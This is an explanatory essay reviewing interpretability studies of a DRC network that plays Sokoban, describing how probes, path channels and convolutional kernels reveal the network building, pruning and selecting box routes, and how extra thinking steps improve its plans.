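Sokoban is also hard in a formal sense. Culberson proved in 1997 that it is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient method for boards of any size would also efficiently solve every problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The boards in these experiments are small, but the conventional search program that Taufeeque and colleagues ran to find optimal solutions still needed between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level.

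The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by algorithm in 2018. Each level is a 10 × 10 grid whose outer ring is wall, leaving an 8 × 8 area with four boxes and four targets. The collection has unfiltered, medium and hard levels. To make the medium and hard sets, Guez and colleagues kept the levels that trained networks had failed to solve, using better networks for the hard set. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on the unfiltered levels for two billion steps, after which it solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of medium ones.

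### The DRC network

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, and claimed that it plans. Their evidence was the network's behaviour. It learned from relatively little data, handled more boxes than it had seen in training, and solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the claim lacked a precise definition of planning. Bush and colleagues add that a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so both groups examined the network's activations.

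Both groups mainly studied the DRC(3,3), which has three memory layers and runs them three times per move. It chooses a move in four stages:

1. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the picture of the board into 32 channels.
2. Three ConvLSTM layers process the result in order. Each layer receives the encoded picture, the output of the layer before it and its own previous output.
3. The network repeats the second stage twice more. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick, and the first layer receives the third layer's output from the previous tick. Three layers and three ticks give nine layers of computation for each move.
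4. An output network with 256 hidden units reads the third layer's final activations and produces a probability for each action, along with an estimate of future reward.

An LSTM is a standard type of network with a memory, which it controls through learned "gates". A ConvLSTM computes its gates by convolution, so it has a separate memory for each square of the board. For every square and channel, it stores two numbers, a cell state c and a hidden state h, and updates them at each tick:

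c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j

h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gate f determines how much of the old cell state remains, i and j together determine what to add, and o determines how much of the result the layer passes on. For example, if c = 0.8, f = 0.5, i = 0.4 and j = 0.5, the new cell state is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. In this network o can be negative, so a channel can mark something with either a strongly negative number or a positive one.

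The hidden state carries most of what the network needs to remember. In their later paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average value at the start of every move, and performance dropped by about 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels.

The filters in the ConvLSTM layers cover 3 × 3 squares, so each layer can pass information only one square in any direction. As a shortcut, the network computes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds these back to every square. The output network has about 0.8 million of the 1.29 million parameters, leaving fewer than half a million for the encoder and the memory layers.

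The two groups trained their own networks. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on a symbolic description of the 8 × 8 area, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for about eight times as many steps on a small colour picture of the full grid. The findings that the two studies share therefore do not depend on one particular set of weights, though differences between the networks could partly explain any differences in the studies' numbers.

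### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues began with a guess about what a plan in such a network might look like. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends on the squares around it, and the network has separate activations for each square. They therefore expected it to store its plan as facts about individual squares, and they tested for two such facts:

- agent approach direction, which is whether the agent will step onto the square again before the episode ends and, if so, from which direction it will next come;
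- box push direction, which is whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the agent will push a box two squares right and then one square up onto a target. For box push direction, the box's starting square and the next square have the value "right", the square after that has "up", and squares that no box will leave have "never". Once the box has left its starting square, the value there changes to "never", unless another box will pass through later. The researchers can fill in these values only after an episode is over, from what the agent did, so a probe that reads them from the activations during the episode is predicting what the agent will do.

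Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest, called 1×1 probes, used only one layer's 32 cell-state activations at the square in question. Most squares never have a box on them again, so a probe could be right most of the time by always outputting "never". To avoid rewarding this, they scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five possible outputs.

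The probes on the second layer score an average of about 0.86 for agent approach direction and 0.93 for box push direction. Probes of the same size on the raw board scored about 0.23 and 0.25, and they never gave a correct answer for three of the four directions.

That baseline is easy to beat, because a single square of the raw board shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. Probes that read a 3 × 3 patch give a more informative comparison. With these, the baseline scores rose to about 0.46 and 0.52, while the scores for the network's second layer rose only slightly, to 0.89 and 0.95. Almost all the information is therefore present at the square itself, as Bush and colleagues had predicted. The picture of the board must contain enough information to work out these routes, since the network does so, but a linear probe limited to a few squares can't work them out.

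The network seems to store the directions in which the agent and boxes will move, as well as which squares they will use. Bush and colleagues tested this with probes that predict only whether the agent or a box will use a square, and these did only slightly better than the probes for directions. When the researchers draw the decoded directions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually form paths from boxes to targets and a path for the agent, though often with flaws such as a missing arrow.

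### Sending the agent the long way round

To find out whether the agent follows these arrows, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long way of doing the same thing. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the boxes and targets are all in one part of the board, which the agent can walk to by a short path or a long one. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes already stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by a short route or a long one. The researchers made 25 levels of each type by hand, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. When the researchers don't intervene, the agent takes the short way.

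At every step of each intervention, the researchers add the probe's weights for "never" to the cell state at every square on the short route. At the start of the long route, they add the weights for the direction that leads along it, until the agent has made that move. The intervention succeeds only if the agent then solves the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers make the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

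| Layer edited | Agent route, trained probe | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeed surprisingly often. For agent routes, their success rates vary widely between the five sets of random vectors, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked often and others hardly ever. The random edits probably succeed because these levels offer only two paths, and any edit that spoils the short one tends to send the agent down the other. I therefore expect that part of the success with agent routes comes from disrupting the short path. The box routes at layer 3 are cleaner evidence, because random edits almost never produce the detour there.

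Bush and colleagues also tried adding the direction of the long route without marking the short one as "never". Success rates fell for both types of level, but much more for agent routes than for box routes. The researchers suggest that the agent chooses where to walk mainly by avoiding squares marked "never", whereas it is better at extending a box route from a given direction. Adding directions at more squares of the long route raised success rates when the edits were weak but lowered them when the edits were strong.

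In the examples shown, an edit changes both the decoded plan and the behaviour. Four steps after the intervention began, the arrows followed the long route, although the researchers had written a direction at only one of its squares. This suggests that the network had computed the rest of the new route itself.

Another experiment used the edits to improve the agent's play. In 200 levels where the agent could block a corridor with a box, the unedited agent always did so and failed. Adding the correct arrow at the corridor's entrance often enabled it to solve the level. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to do this consistently. The effect depended on the layer. At layer 2, adding the agent's step into the corridor worked very well, but adding a push that would move the box aside worked no better than a random edit.

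### A test on hard levels

The representations that guide the agent on handcrafted levels may not guide it through a difficult puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues, working at the same time as Bush and colleagues, trained and tested their probes on the hard Boxoban levels. Each probe read 192 activations at a square, made up of the cell and hidden states of all three layers. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the network is still forming its plan.

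The probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, compared with 72.3 for agent directions. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. That is a long time in this game, since half the unfiltered training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer, so the 50-step figure can describe only the longer episodes.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers chose a direction in which the box or agent was not about to move. At the relevant square, they raised the probe's score for that direction to a set value, lowered its scores for the other answers to zero, and checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly.

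| Probe | F1 score | Average success of edits | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The average for box directions is low partly because many of the requested pushes would make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that edits seemed to work only when they did not lead to an obvious deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if it later needed to move it away. They therefore introduced the best-case measure, which counts a success if at least one of the three alternative directions works without causing such a deadlock.

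Having three attempts could explain the whole increase from the average to the best-case figures. Three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance of success would produce at least one success 87% of the time, which is more than the observed 82.5%. Three attempts at 7.1% would do so about 20% of the time, almost exactly the best-case figure for agent directions. Evidence for the deadlock explanation therefore has to come from the cases that the researchers observed. The average of 49.3% is still substantial for an edit at a single square in a hard puzzle.

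The network can also revise its stored plan. When the researchers forced the agent to begin a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. In one nearly empty level, they guided the agent for four steps by editing box directions. When they stopped, it switched to a shorter route.

### Why the studies differ on the agent's own moves

Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's walk in up to 98.8% of their trials, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed its move in only 7.1% of theirs. The tests were very different. Bush and colleagues tried to steer the agent onto a harmless detour that still led to the boxes, while Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make it change direction arbitrarily in the middle of hard puzzles, where most alternative moves would serve no purpose.

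The edits differed too. Bush and colleagues changed every square of the short path and the start of the long one, and kept doing so as the agent walked. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the agent's current square, so the old plan in the surrounding squares may have overridden the edit. The probes also differed slightly, since Bush and colleagues predicted how the agent would arrive at a square, and Taufeeque and colleagues predicted how it would leave.

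Another difference is that the later paper's tests included steps on which the agent was pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues explain there that the channels for agent movement influence the agent only while it is not pushing. When it is pushing, the box's route determines the move. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent has to walk to the boxes before it can push anything, so its own arrows determine which way it goes.

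Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed part of this explanation in 2024 using simple levels they designed. In a level with a single box next to a target and two equally good paths for the agent, editing agent directions reliably determined which path the agent took. In more open levels with many possible paths, such edits had less influence, and box directions guided the agent better. The researchers concluded that the network prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance.

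These results make the disagreement much less puzzling, but they do not show how much each difference contributes. An obvious next test would be to repeat the edits on hard levels, using only the steps where the agent walks without pushing a box, and to vary the number of squares edited. Taufeeque and colleagues say that edits affect hard levels only with their more exact method. They also say, incorrectly, that Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes on toy levels. Bush and colleagues used handcrafted levels only for the interventions and scored the probes on ordinary Boxoban levels.

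### Path channels

A probe combines many activations, so it doesn't show which of them hold the plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a hint that combining activations might be unnecessary. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks meant to separate activations into individually meaningful features, on the hidden state of their Sokoban network. Every feature they could interpret already existed in a single channel. For predicting the agent's next action, the original channels scored an average of 5.9 F1 points higher than the autoencoder's features.

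Taufeeque and colleagues then inspected all 96 hidden-state channels of the same network, 32 in each layer. They labelled 59 of them path channels, because these show where boxes or the agent will go. In a box-down channel, for instance, a high activation at a square means a box there will move down. The researchers could read routes directly from the channels, without training a probe, but they had to allow for many channels being shifted by a square or two relative to the board and some marking a move with a negative number.

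The table lists all the groups. The last column gives the share of 10,000 cases in which editing the channels made the agent take an alternative action, with success defined as in the best-case measure above.

| Group | Number of channels | What the channels carry | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square | 53.2% |
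| Combined path | 29 | Movements in two or more directions | Not reported separately |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next action, at every square | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly the locations of targets, in some cases of boxes or the agent | Not reported separately |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify | Not reported separately |

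The first three groups are the path channels, and the other groups make up the remaining 37 channels. Editing the box-movement and agent-movement channels together succeeded 88.1% of the time, only slightly more often than editing the box-movement channels alone.

The groups turn a plan into an action in sequence. The network fills the box-movement channels by extending paths from boxes and targets. The agent-movement channels copy these paths, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind the box it pushes, and add the agent's path to the box. The grid-next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and the pooled-next-action channels spread it across the board for the output network. Edits at the end of this sequence almost always succeed because they replace the move the network has already selected.

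The labels depend on human judgement, so the researchers checked them with a regression that predicted each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the future movements of the agent and boxes. The correlation between actual and predicted activations averaged 66.4% for box-movement channels, 50.8% for agent-movement channels and 48.0% for combined channels. When the regression used only the current contents of the board, the correlations stayed below 20%, so these channels carry information about the future. However, the unlabelled channels reached 40.2%, not far below the combined ones, so the 59 path channels may not be sharply distinct from the rest.

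#### Moves for now and moves for later

One arrow per square is not always enough, because a level may require one box to cross a square from left to right and another to move down from the same square later. Bush and colleagues' concept of box push direction includes only the next push, so it would leave out the second one until the first was over.

The network stores the earlier move in short-term channels, which predict movements up to about 10 steps ahead, and the later move in long-term channels, which predict those about 10 to 50 steps ahead. In the example, the short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active at the shared square. Before the first move, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. After the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the second move passes from the long-term "down" channel to the short-term one.

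#### Erasing the network's memory of its plan

Erasing the memory of the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels, which supports the division between them. But the network recomputed each erased channel from the picture and the unedited channels, so the agent could rebuild part of a route before each move, especially a short route. The 57.6% reduction therefore measures the value of remembering the plan between moves, and removing the path channels altogether might lower the solve rate further. The 10.5% reduction shows that the other channels also store something useful, even if it isn't a route.

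### What the probes picked up besides the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes identified a "predictive, not causal representation". Training gives a probe weight on any activation that helps predict the agent's moves, including channels that only correlate with the plan. Editing activations along the probe's direction therefore changes those channels too.

Suppose one channel determines where a box goes, and a second channel rises and falls with it but has no effect on the agent. A probe might give each channel a weight of 1. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score by 2 adds 1 to each channel, so half the change goes to a channel that cannot affect the move. A stronger edit would compensate, but it would also push the second channel further from its normal values.

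The comparison with path channels supports this explanation better for the agent than for boxes. Editing the agent-movement channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the agent-direction probe. For boxes, the corresponding figures are 86.3% (±2.1 percentage points) and 82.5% (±2.5 percentage points), so the ranges overlap. Some of the gap may come from the levels used in the tests, which were hard for the probes and, as far as the paper indicates, medium for the channels.

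The phrase "not causal" is too strong. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, edits along the box probe's directions at layer 3 made the agent take the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits. The probes evidently captured information that the agent uses, mixed with information that it does not use in the same way. Path channels describe the plan better because they separate these two kinds of information more cleanly and can be read without training a probe.

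### Routes without a complete order of moves

The probes and path channels reveal only part of the agent's schedule. The arrows give a route for each box, and the short-term and long-term channels roughly indicate when some moves will happen. But if the agent could push either of two boxes next, the box arrows alone do not show which one it will push. The agent sometimes pushes one box a few squares, moves a second box and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot yet explain how the network determines when to switch boxes.

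The agent's own arrows supply part of the missing order, since they show where it will walk between pushes. But they are less reliable than the box arrows, both as predictions and as targets for editing. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues called the box routes a plan because the routes contain most of the information needed to solve a level. That seems fair, since the main difficulty in Sokoban is finding routes that don't block one another. But some levels also depend on which box moves first, and it is still unclear where the network stores that choice, or whether it makes the choice only when it has to act.

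## How the Sokoban network builds, prunes and selects a plan

The path channels show which routes the network holds at a given moment, but not how it arrived at them. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), another version of the paper on path channels, investigates this by examining the network's weights as well as its activations. The relevant weights are in the kernels, the small filters of the convolutional layers. A 3 × 3 kernel determines how much each square of one channel receives from the same square and its eight neighbours in another channel.

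The network applies the same kernels at every square of every level, so a mechanism in the kernels should also operate on levels that nobody has examined, whereas a pattern in the activations might be specific to the levels studied.

There are 4,096 kernels between two layers (32 × 32 pairs of channels times four gates). With so many to read, the researchers ranked the inputs to a channel by the largest amount each adds anywhere on the board, and concentrated on the biggest contributors. They treated what they saw in the kernels as hypotheses and tested several by changing weights or activations.

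### Starting a route from both ends

The encoder's two convolutional layers have nothing nonlinear between them, so the researchers could multiply them with the first kernel of the memory layer to get a single 9 × 9 kernel. This kernel maps the picture directly to a gate, which let the researchers see which objects on the board switch on which channel.

In the first layer's box-movement channels, these kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent a few squares away. A box activates squares ahead of it in the channel's direction (to its right in a box-right channel), and a target activates squares behind it (to its left). Short pieces of route therefore appear at both ends of a route almost immediately. However, one of the box-right channels starts pieces only at boxes and the agent, not at targets.

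### Extending the route

The network must then lengthen these pieces until they meet. It does this with what Taufeeque and colleagues call linear plan extension kernels, which pass activation from each square to the next one, either forward or backward along the channel's direction. In a box-right channel, the forward kernel activates the next square to the right, because a box that moves right arrives there. The backward kernel activates the square to the left, because a box must have been there before it moved right.

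Turn plan extension kernels connect channels for different directions, so a route that has been going down can continue to the right. The same turn kernel handles turns in both forward and backward extension. Its weights are smaller than those for going straight, so the network tends to extend routes in straight lines and mostly turns when an obstacle has stopped the straight extension.

Each layer has its own copy of the plan and can carry activation one square further, so a route could in principle grow by up to three squares per tick. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which build the path from the agent to the box.

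The clear pattern of forward and backward extension comes from averaging over many kernels. In images of the individual kernels that link box-down channels to one another, Taufeeque and colleagues report that many show the ideal pattern but most don't. The explanation can still hold, because the network adds up the contributions of many kernels, and their sum can extend a route even if few of them would do so neatly alone. But the researchers have described only the kernels' combined effect, not the function of each one.

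### Stopping at walls and targets

On their own, the extension kernels would continue a route past its target or into a wall. Negative contributions at these squares prevent this. They come from the encoder and from the entity channels, which mark where the targets and other objects are.

The researchers show this for a finished route in a box-right channel. Applying the forward and backward kernels to the route spreads activation onto the target's square at one end and the box's square at the other. The encoder and the target channels add negative amounts at those squares, which counteract this activation.

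### Pruning a blocked route

When a route ends at a wall, the network has to remove the whole route rather than just stop extending it, because the rest would still compete with better routes. It does this with the same kernels that built the route. An extension kernel multiplies a neighbouring square's activation by a positive weight, so it spreads negative values as well as positive ones. If the activation at the end of a route becomes strongly negative, the backward kernel spreads that negative value towards the start.

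A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a route in a box-right channel starts at the box's square and crosses squares B and C before it reaches a wall. At every tick, B and C each take the average value of the squares to their left and right. The box's square takes 0.3 from the encoder plus half the value of B. All three squares start at 0.6, and the wall's square stays at −2.

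| Illustrative values | Box's square | B | C | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −2 |
| After 1 tick | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.70 | −2 |
| After 2 ticks | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.70 | −2 |
| After 3 ticks | 0.28 | −0.05 | −1.03 | −2 |

The negative signal takes three ticks to reach the box. If the box-down channel has a value of 0.4 at the box's square, going right is the stronger option at first, but going down is stronger after the third tick.

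Taufeeque and colleagues traced a real case on a 20 × 20 level, which has four times the area of the training boards. Working backward from the target, the network reached a junction, D1, where it could continue straight in the box-down channel or turn in the box-right channel. The straight path received much more activation, so the plan continued to a wall at D2, turned, and met another wall at D3. There the output gate o of the box-right channel became strongly negative, which made the channel's activation negative too.

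The negative value then spread from D3 back towards D2 and weakened the box-down route at D1, which let the alternative route from D1 grow. The alternative route met the route coming from the box, and this solved the level. The network had built the failed segment backward from the target, so the forward kernel undid it. The conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, show the segment at the wall and then the correct route in place 12 ticks (four moves) later.

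To test whether the negative values cause the change of route, the researchers forced the activations at the wall squares near D3 to be positive. The network then kept the failed segment and tried to connect the two ends straight through the wall. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the explanation predicts this specific error. An edit that merely disrupted the network would more likely have left it without a coherent route.

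### Choosing between two routes

When walls rule out neither of two routes, the network must still select one, because a box can't move both right and down from the same square at once. It selects a route through the kernels that connect the short-term box-movement channels for different directions. On average, each channel strengthens its own activation at a square and weakens that of the channels for other directions. A small advantage therefore grows until only one direction is active, a process the researchers call winner-takes-all.

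They demonstrate it on a level with one box, one target and two equally good routes, one going down and then right and the other going right and then down. The following board is invented, but the order of events and the times come from their example. Suppose the target is three squares to the right of the box and three squares below it, with a 2 × 2 block of wall in the middle and free floor all around. Let d and r stand for the activations of the down and right channels at the box's own square, and suppose that they change at each tick as follows:

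d′ = 1.6d − 0.6r

r′ = 1.5r − 0.6d

Any negative result becomes zero. The weights are also invented, and the real network spreads this calculation over several channels, gates and layers. Only the tie-breaker comes from the real kernels, where the down channel reinforces itself slightly more than the right channel does. Steps and ticks both count from zero.

| Time | d (illustrative) | r (illustrative) | What happens on the board |
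|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The encoder has made both routes visible |
| Step 0, tick 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Extension kernels lengthen both routes from both ends |
| Step 1, tick 0 | 0.53 | 0.38 | Extension continues, and down pulls ahead at the box |
| Step 1, tick 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 | Down suppresses right more and more strongly |
| Step 1, tick 2 | 0.85 | 0.00 | Only down is left at the box's square |

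In the researchers' example, the network likewise settles the direction at the box's square at step 1, tick 2, and the extension kernels keep working on the routes until step 2, tick 1. The agent acts at the end of every step, so it makes its first move before the network has settled the box's direction. This often does no harm, since the agent may have to walk to the box first.

The researchers then set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero and ran the same level again. Both routes stayed active, so the network needs these kernels to choose between them in this level. In the invented equations, this change corresponds to deleting the two terms with 0.6, after which neither number can fall. However, the level was built to isolate this mechanism, and in ordinary levels other influences could favor one direction before the two compete on equal terms.

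When the routes differ in length, the outcome depends on which one connects to the target first. A short route usually connects sooner because it needs fewer extensions, so the network tends to select short routes without measuring their length. Taufeeque and colleagues find no sign that activation strength encodes a route's length. In their slides, they nevertheless call it "sort of a value function", because it determines which route survives. In ordinary planning programs, a value function estimates how good a position or plan is.

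#### When the competition appears in training

The researchers also looked for the winner-takes-all structure in copies of the network saved during training. They measured the average weight with which a direction's channels feed themselves (self) and the average weight with which they feed channels for other directions (cross), and combined the two:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The score rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the two billion steps of training. The paper describes this as a rapid phase transition. But the score can make the change look sharper than it was, because it equals +1 whenever the self weight is positive and the cross weight is negative, however small both are. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 would give the same score as the final weights of about 0.5 and −0.2. The score does show that the weights had the right signs very early, and their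 magnitudes kept growing for the rest of training.

#### From a route to a single move

A similar subtraction selects the agent's next move. The four grid-next-action channels all receive a positive contribution at the agent's square. The agent-movement channels for each direction then subtract from the next-action channels for the other three directions. This leaves one next-action channel strongly active at the agent's square by the second of the three ticks.

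### Two boxes that use the same square

The winner-takes-all step applies only to the short-term channels, so the long-term channels can still hold later moves. If it applied to the whole plan, one box's next move could erase the move that another box must make from the same square later.

The gates control when the later move passes into the short-term channel. In the researchers' example, a push to the right comes before a push down. The long-term down channel feeds the output gate o of a short-term down channel throughout, while the short-term right channel keeps that down channel's j gate nearly closed. The short-term down channel needs both gates open to activate, since its cell state c is roughly i × j and its activation is o × tanh(c).

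With illustrative values of 0.8 for i and 0.9 for o, a nearly closed gate of j = 0.05 gives c = 0.04 and an activation of about 0.04. If j rises to 0.9, c becomes 0.72 and the activation about 0.56. The signal for the down move is present throughout, but the move becomes active only when the right move stops keeping the gate closed.

The network erases moves from its plan after the agent has carried them out. When the next picture arrives, encoder kernels detect the new positions of the agent and the boxes. Their output has the opposite sign to the plan, so it cancels the last move. The stopping signals then prevent the extension kernels from extending the route back over squares that the box has already left.

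### In what sense the kernels are a transition model

A transition model is the part of a planning program that specifies which state results from taking a given action in a given state. In a route-finder, the map is the transition model because it shows which junction each road leads to. The extension kernels contain this kind of information. The forward kernel of the box-right channel encodes that a box moving right ends up one square to the right, and the backward kernel encodes where such a box must have come from. The network learned these facts without being given them as rules, because they helped it earn reward.

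The kernels encode only part of a transition model. In the version of the paper in the ICLR 2026 proceedings, Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found "part of a learned transition model", while the other version has the words "finding a transition model and value function" in its title. The narrower claim is better, because the kernels extend a route for each box separately and never represent a whole board that results from a move. A full transition model would take an action and the current positions of the agent and all the boxes, and return their next positions.

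The agent must also be able to stand behind the box to push it, so a wall there makes the push impossible even if the floor ahead is free. An extension kernel that only activates the next square in the direction of travel doesn't account for this, or for the fact that a box pushed into a corridor may cut the agent off from the rest of the level. Other parts of the network must supply this information for the plan to reflect these constraints.

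### How this compares with the earlier picture

Bush and colleagues had inferred much of this procedure before anyone analysed the kernels. They used probes to decode the box routes of their own Sokoban network at successive ticks and moves, mostly in handmade levels. They saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, and described this as parallelized bidirectional search. Ordinary planning programs usually extend one possibility at a time, whereas a convolutional network applies its kernels to every square at once.

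The kernels explain several of Bush and colleagues' stranger examples. In some levels, the researchers left out the agent, so nothing could move, but the network still drew routes from boxes to targets, as one would expect if routes start at boxes and targets and the extension kernels extend them. The network also drew sensible routes in levels with five or six boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four. The kernels work the same way however many boxes there are.

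Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of five examples and kept the longer route in the other two. They conjecture that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for others.

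Pruning and winner-takes-all together suggest a simpler explanation. A new wall adds a negative signal to the route, which the kernels can carry back along the route until it collapses. A newly opened gap adds no negative signal to the old route, so that route can keep suppressing the new one at the square where they diverge. This explanation is untested, and Bush and colleagues trained their network separately from Taufeeque and colleagues'. Still, Taufeeque and colleagues found extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most of them, so Bush and colleagues' network may well contain both.

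The mechanisms found in the kernels don't fully explain some other examples. In one, the network first planned to push a box up through a corridor, although the agent could not get below the box to push it. Over the next few moves, the network replaced this route with a longer one that avoided the corridor. In another, pushing a box down a corridor would have cut the agent off from a second box and its target, and the network dropped that route within a few ticks. Planning an impossible push and correcting it later is consistent with extension kernels that ignore the agent's position. But a negative signal at a wall can't explain the correction in the second example, because the box could reach the end of the corridor and the problem was the agent's lost access to the other box and target.

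The network also resolved conflicts between boxes. In five examples, it first planned routes for two boxes to the same target, then rerouted one of them to another target. In one example, the upper box could reach only the shared target, and the network rerouted the lower box. Winner-takes-all selects among directions at a single square, so it does not settle a conflict between boxes whose routes reach the target from different sides and share no earlier square.

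Taufeeque and colleagues' account allows for such corrections. Any channel that adds activation to a route strengthens it, and any that subtracts activation weakens it, so the network could have learned special rules that work this way for blocked corridors or disputed targets. Finding those rules would require identifying the channels that carry them.

### What remains unexplained

The most obvious place to look is the 21 unlabeled channels, which make up more than a fifth of the total. The researchers say in one place that these channels are not very useful. Elsewhere they say the channels are sometimes important and seem to come into play on harder levels, which is why they call them heuristics. If the second account is right, the unexplained channels matter most on the levels where planning is difficult.

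Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several of the short-term channels predict the next action with an AUC above 99% (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). This shows that the short-term channels contain the chosen move, but it doesn't rule out another channel influencing the same move by a different path. Edits to the next-action channels succeed almost every time, which is better evidence that everything passes through a narrow stage at the end, though it doesn't show how each influence gets there.

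Some behaviour of whole routes is also unexplained. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. The kernels for straight extension and turns do not explain this directed growth. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can also switch the network to a different plan for no reason related to the best solution.

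Both versions of the paper therefore say, accurately, that the researchers "partially" reverse-engineered the network. They have identified the weights that start, lengthen, stop and remove a route, and those that choose one route over another, and they have confirmed the removal and selection mechanisms by experiment. Someone who knew these mechanisms could probably predict what the network would do on a board with one box and a few walls, but could not yet do so reliably on a hard level with four boxes, where an irrelevant change to one square can alter the plan.

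## What extra computation does for the plan

If the network builds and prunes its routes over several ticks, it should play better when it has more ticks before it makes a push. Both research groups tested this by giving their networks extra time and decoding the plan during it.

### Thinking steps

In a thinking step, the experimenters show the network the same board again and ignore the action it outputs. The network's memory carries over, so each thinking step adds three ticks of computation. Taufeeque and colleagues gave their DRC(3,3) varying numbers of thinking steps at the start of medium levels. Six steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percentage points, but the share dropped slightly with more than 16 steps. Their later paper gives the figures for all three sets of levels.

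| Levels | Solved without thinking steps | Solved with six thinking steps | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 99.3% | 99.7% | 57% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% | 20% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% | 12% |

The 57% figure is based on very few failures, so the medium and hard levels are more informative. On those levels, extra time helps, but most failures remain.

The 4.7-point gain is also a net figure. With six thinking steps, the agent newly solved 6.9% of medium levels and newly failed 2.2%. It finished another 19.0% with a higher total reward, usually because it took fewer steps, and 5.3% with a lower one. In one of the slower cases, the agent began with a different box and then had to walk back for the others.

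Much of the benefit comes from not pushing the first box too early. In levels that the agent solved only with the thinking steps, without them it put its first box on a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than its average across all levels. An unfinished plan may already contain a short route for the nearest box but not the longer route that this box would block.

However, the researchers selected these levels by outcome, and every failed attempt contains some mistake, so the comparison alone can't show that early pushes cause most failures. The corridor levels of Bush and colleagues, which the agent always failed without help, isolate the cause better. The agent starts one square away from the box it must not push into the entrance, so it can make the level unsolvable almost immediately. With thinking steps, it solved the vast majority of these levels. Edits to the stored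 plan had also let it solve many of them, so the agent probably uses the extra time to fill in the missing part of the plan.

Levels with longer optimal solutions tend to need more thinking steps, but the number of steps barely correlates with how much work a conventional search program must do.

### How the plan changes while the board stands still

Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and used probes to decode its plan after each of the 15 ticks. In all three layers, the decoded directions for the agent and the boxes became steadily better predictions of what happened later in the episode.

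Taufeeque and colleagues found the same improvement for box directions. They also measured the length of the plan by adding up the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes. The chains grew considerably over the thinking steps and also between the three ticks of a single step, as expected from the extension kernels. Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from the probe, though, because the researchers trained it without the first five steps of each episode and it may be inaccurate on very early plans.

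Bush and colleagues treat the accuracy of the decoded directions as a measure of the plan's quality, but it measures how well the plan predicts the agent's behaviour. An agent that settled on a plan that couldn't solve the level and carried it out would also score well. The evidence that plans get better, and not just more settled, is that the agent solves more levels.

### When the ability appears in training

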